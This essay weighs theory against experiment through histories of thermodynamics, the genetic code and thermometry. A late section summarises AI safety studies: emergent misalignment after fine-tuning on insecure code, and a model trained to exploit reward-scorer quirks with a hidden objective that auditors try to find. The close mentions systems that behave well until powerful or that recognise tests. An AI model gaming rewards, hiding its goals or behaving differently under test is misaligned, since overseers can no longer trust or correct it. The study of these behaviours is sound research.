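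No accepted theory explained why this worked. In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer refused to believe that Cornish engines could do more than twice as much as James Watt's best, because it contradicted the theory of heat at the time. The engines were that good, so a clear theory led him to reject correct data.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot had asked more generally in 1824 how much work any engine can get from a given amount of heat. *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics* (Norton, 2022) explains Carnot's argument. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that an engine does 10 units of work while 100 units of heat pass through it from a furnace to a cold tank. Suppose it is also reversible, so that 10 units of work can make it carry the 100 units of heat back to the furnace. If a rival engine could do 12 units of work with the same heat, someone could use 10 of them to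 run the first engine backwards. All the heat would be back in the furnace, and 2 units of work would have come from nothing. Since this is impossible, no engine can do better than a reversible one, and it makes no difference whether the engine uses steam, air or alcohol.

Carnot didn't get this from data on engines alone. Norton traces much of it to Carnot's father, Lazare, who had shown that waterwheels and other machines work best when nothing in them collides with a jolt. In a heat engine, the equivalent of a jolt is heat passing between two things at very different temperatures.

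Two of Carnot's concepts were also faulty. He thought of heat as a fluid that nothing can create or destroy. This was wrong, but it helped him see that the cold side of an engine matters as much as the furnace, because heat that can't disappear has to leave the engine somewhere. His reversible process is a contradiction if taken literally, since everything in it has to be perfectly balanced and yet move. Students of thermodynamics still struggle with this.

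De Oliveira (2025), in *Reflections of Sadi Carnot*, says that hardly anyone noticed the book for twenty years. From 1850, Rudolf Clausius kept Carnot's claim that only the two temperatures matter, but dropped the claim that the same amount of heat leaves the engine as enters it. The largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is then

1 − *T*₂/*T*₁

where *T*₁ is the temperature of the hot side and *T*₂ that of the cold side, both measured from absolute zero. With a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C, the limit is about 26 per cent. With a boiler at 200 °C it is about 34 per cent. Steam at higher pressure is hotter, so the formula helps explain what the Cornish engineers had found by trial and error.

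This history is evidence against the view that engineers need clear concepts to make progress. It also suggests that data are not enough, because the monthly reports never revealed that there was a limit. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023) says that the two developments happened at the same time, and that the theory eventually helped engineers see where to look for improvements.

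### Two plans for life

The story of DNA is less one-sided than Kwa first suggested. Von Neumann had resolved a real confusion about how a machine could reproduce. Suppose a machine builds whatever its plans describe. To reproduce, it needs a plan of itself, and its offspring needs one too. If the plan has to include a description of the plan, that description must include another, and so on forever. Von Neumann's solution was for the machine to use the plan twice, first following it as instructions and then copying it without interpreting it. Cells do the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

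Von Neumann's theory was correct, but it had almost no effect on the discovery. The biologist Sydney Brenner later said that von Neumann had essentially explained how DNA must work, and that biologists hadn't known about the theory. They also couldn't have learned from it which molecule to examine.

Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944), which aysja mentions, had much more influence. He reasoned that the hereditary material must be stable, like a crystal, but that a crystal with one repeating pattern could carry hardly any information. It should therefore be an "aperiodic" crystal, made of a few kinds of parts in an irregular order. James Watson and Francis Crick both credited the book with guiding them, but they still needed Rosalind Franklin's X-ray pictures. Schrödinger also wrongly thought the chromosomes were both the plan and the builder, while von Neumann correctly separated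 the two.

Biologists then had to find out how the plan works. DNA has four kinds of "letters" and proteins have twenty kinds of building blocks. Pairs of letters allow only 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which is too few, so the cell probably reads at least three letters at a time. This reasoning from first principles was sound, but three letters allow 64 combinations, and nobody knew why there should be so many.

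In 1957 Crick and two colleagues published an ingenious answer. They proposed that only some triplets code for an amino acid, and that these are chosen so that a cell gets nonsense if it starts reading at the wrong letter.

- AAA can't have a meaning, because in a row of As the cell couldn't tell where a triplet begins. The same is true of the other three triplets with identical letters, which leaves 60.
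- If ABC has a meaning, BCA and CAB can't, because they appear when someone starts reading ABCABC one or two letters late. So at most one triplet in each group of three has a meaning.

This gives 60/3 = 20, exactly the number of building blocks, but the theory was wrong. In 1961 Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei gave a bacterial extract a strand of RNA, the working copy that cells make of DNA, in which every letter was the same. Under the theory, such a strand should code for nothing, but the extract made a chain of one particular building block.

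So first principles helped people rule out possibilities, such as a code with pairs of letters or a crystal with one repeating pattern. But when people used them to choose among the many that remained, even a remarkable numerical match misled them.

### Measuring something before you know what it is

Temperature doesn't fit either side's account. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang describes its history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). Early thermometer makers had a circular problem. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature, but they needed a reliable thermometer to measure that temperature.

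People began with instruments that showed only whether something was getting hotter or colder. They trusted these instruments because the readings mostly agreed with what they felt by hand, then began to trust the instruments over touch when the two disagreed. For a numerical scale, they needed fixed points, such as the temperature of boiling water. Jean-André Deluc found that water can get well above its usual boiling point if it contains no dissolved air, and others found that the temperature of the steam is steadier than that of the water.

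Next they had to decide which liquid to use. Deluc mixed equal amounts of hot and cold water and checked which thermometer came closest to showing the halfway temperature. Mercury did best, but the test assumes that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature, and nobody could check that without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

In the 1840s Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. Whatever temperature is, two thermometers of the same type should give the same reading under the same conditions. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave noticeably different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much better. This showed that mercury was a poor standard, though air could still be an imperfect one.

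In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed defining temperature by the work an ideal engine could do, which according to Carnot doesn't depend on any particular substance. De Oliveira notes that Thomson couldn't find Carnot's book and knew the theory only from someone else's paper.

Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start measuring with a concept they know to be imperfect, and the measurements help them correct it. But nobody could have derived Regnault's test or Thomson's definition from measurements alone, so someone also had to think about the concept at each stage.

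### Failures that few people remember

Like Soares's examples of formalization, all three cases end in success, so they don't show how often either approach fails. Experiments can fail too. In the nineteenth century, researchers measured thousands of skulls to learn about intelligence and character, but more measurements didn't correct their mistaken idea of how skulls related to these traits. People also remember Carnot's correct limit more readily than Crick's incorrect code.

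Selection also affects which parts of a success people remember. Carnot and the Cornish engineers were working at the same time, and he knew about their engines, yet he seems to have thought first and they seem to have experimented first. Kwa told the story of DNA without Schrödinger and later said he had forgotten that part.

### Two experiments on language models

Recent alignment research has some of the back-and-forth that Chang describes. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes and no warning to the user. After this training, about a fifth of the model's answers to selected questions unrelated to code were alarming, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

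When Betley and colleagues used the same faulty code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the alarming answers almost disappeared. What the model learned seems to have depended on what the code implied about its writer's intentions, which a description of the training as teaching one bad habit would leave out. It would be hard to establish this just by thinking about the word "misaligned". But to think of the comparison, someone had to suspect that intention mattered, because the code itself was the same.

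In the other experiment, the concept came first. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues started from the distinction between a system's own objective and the one its developers train for, and tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective. They trained a model to exploit supposed quirks in the program that scores its answers. For instance, the program supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so the model put chocolate even into dishes where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or its training data, did not.

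The distinction made it possible to say what the auditors should look for and when they had succeeded, without requiring a general theory of goals. The result doesn't show that such audits would find an objective that arose by accident, because the researchers had planted this one themselves.

### When each order works

Kwa later suggested that thinking about concepts and collecting data both have diminishing returns. In a young field, where people have done little of either, a new concept can be very valuable. Once the field has good concepts, the next gain is more likely to come from a new instrument or more experiments. AI doesn't fit this account well, because researchers have already done an enormous number of experiments but are still confused about agency, and Kwa wasn't sure what to conclude from this.

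As with the bakers who knew nothing about yeast, experimenters have the better case when results come back quickly, failures do little harm, and success can be measured without settling the theory. Under these conditions, someone who insists on clear concepts first will probably be overtaken. The Cornish mines met these conditions. A mine owner could see how much water an engine had pumped without knowing what heat was, and if he chose a bad design, he wasted some coal and read about a better one in next month's report.

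Thinking before experimenting makes more sense when people have plenty of data but don't know which of it matters, or when they would have to act before they had any data. It also helps when the question is whether something is possible, since testing any number of engines could not have shown that a better one was impossible. But Crick's code is a reason to keep such reasoning short and test it as soon as possible. People who reason this way also need a way to find out if they are wrong, which Kwa felt his team lacked.

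For AI alignment, the answer depends largely on whether today's failures resemble the ones that would matter most. Dewey expected that if a lack of theory were dangerous, weaker systems would show some of the problems early enough for researchers to respond. He made an exception for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to get its way. Experiments can still help with that danger, as Marks and colleagues showed by deliberately creating a small version of it. But if developers test only a system's behavior, and it recognizes the tests, they will learn very little from further good results.
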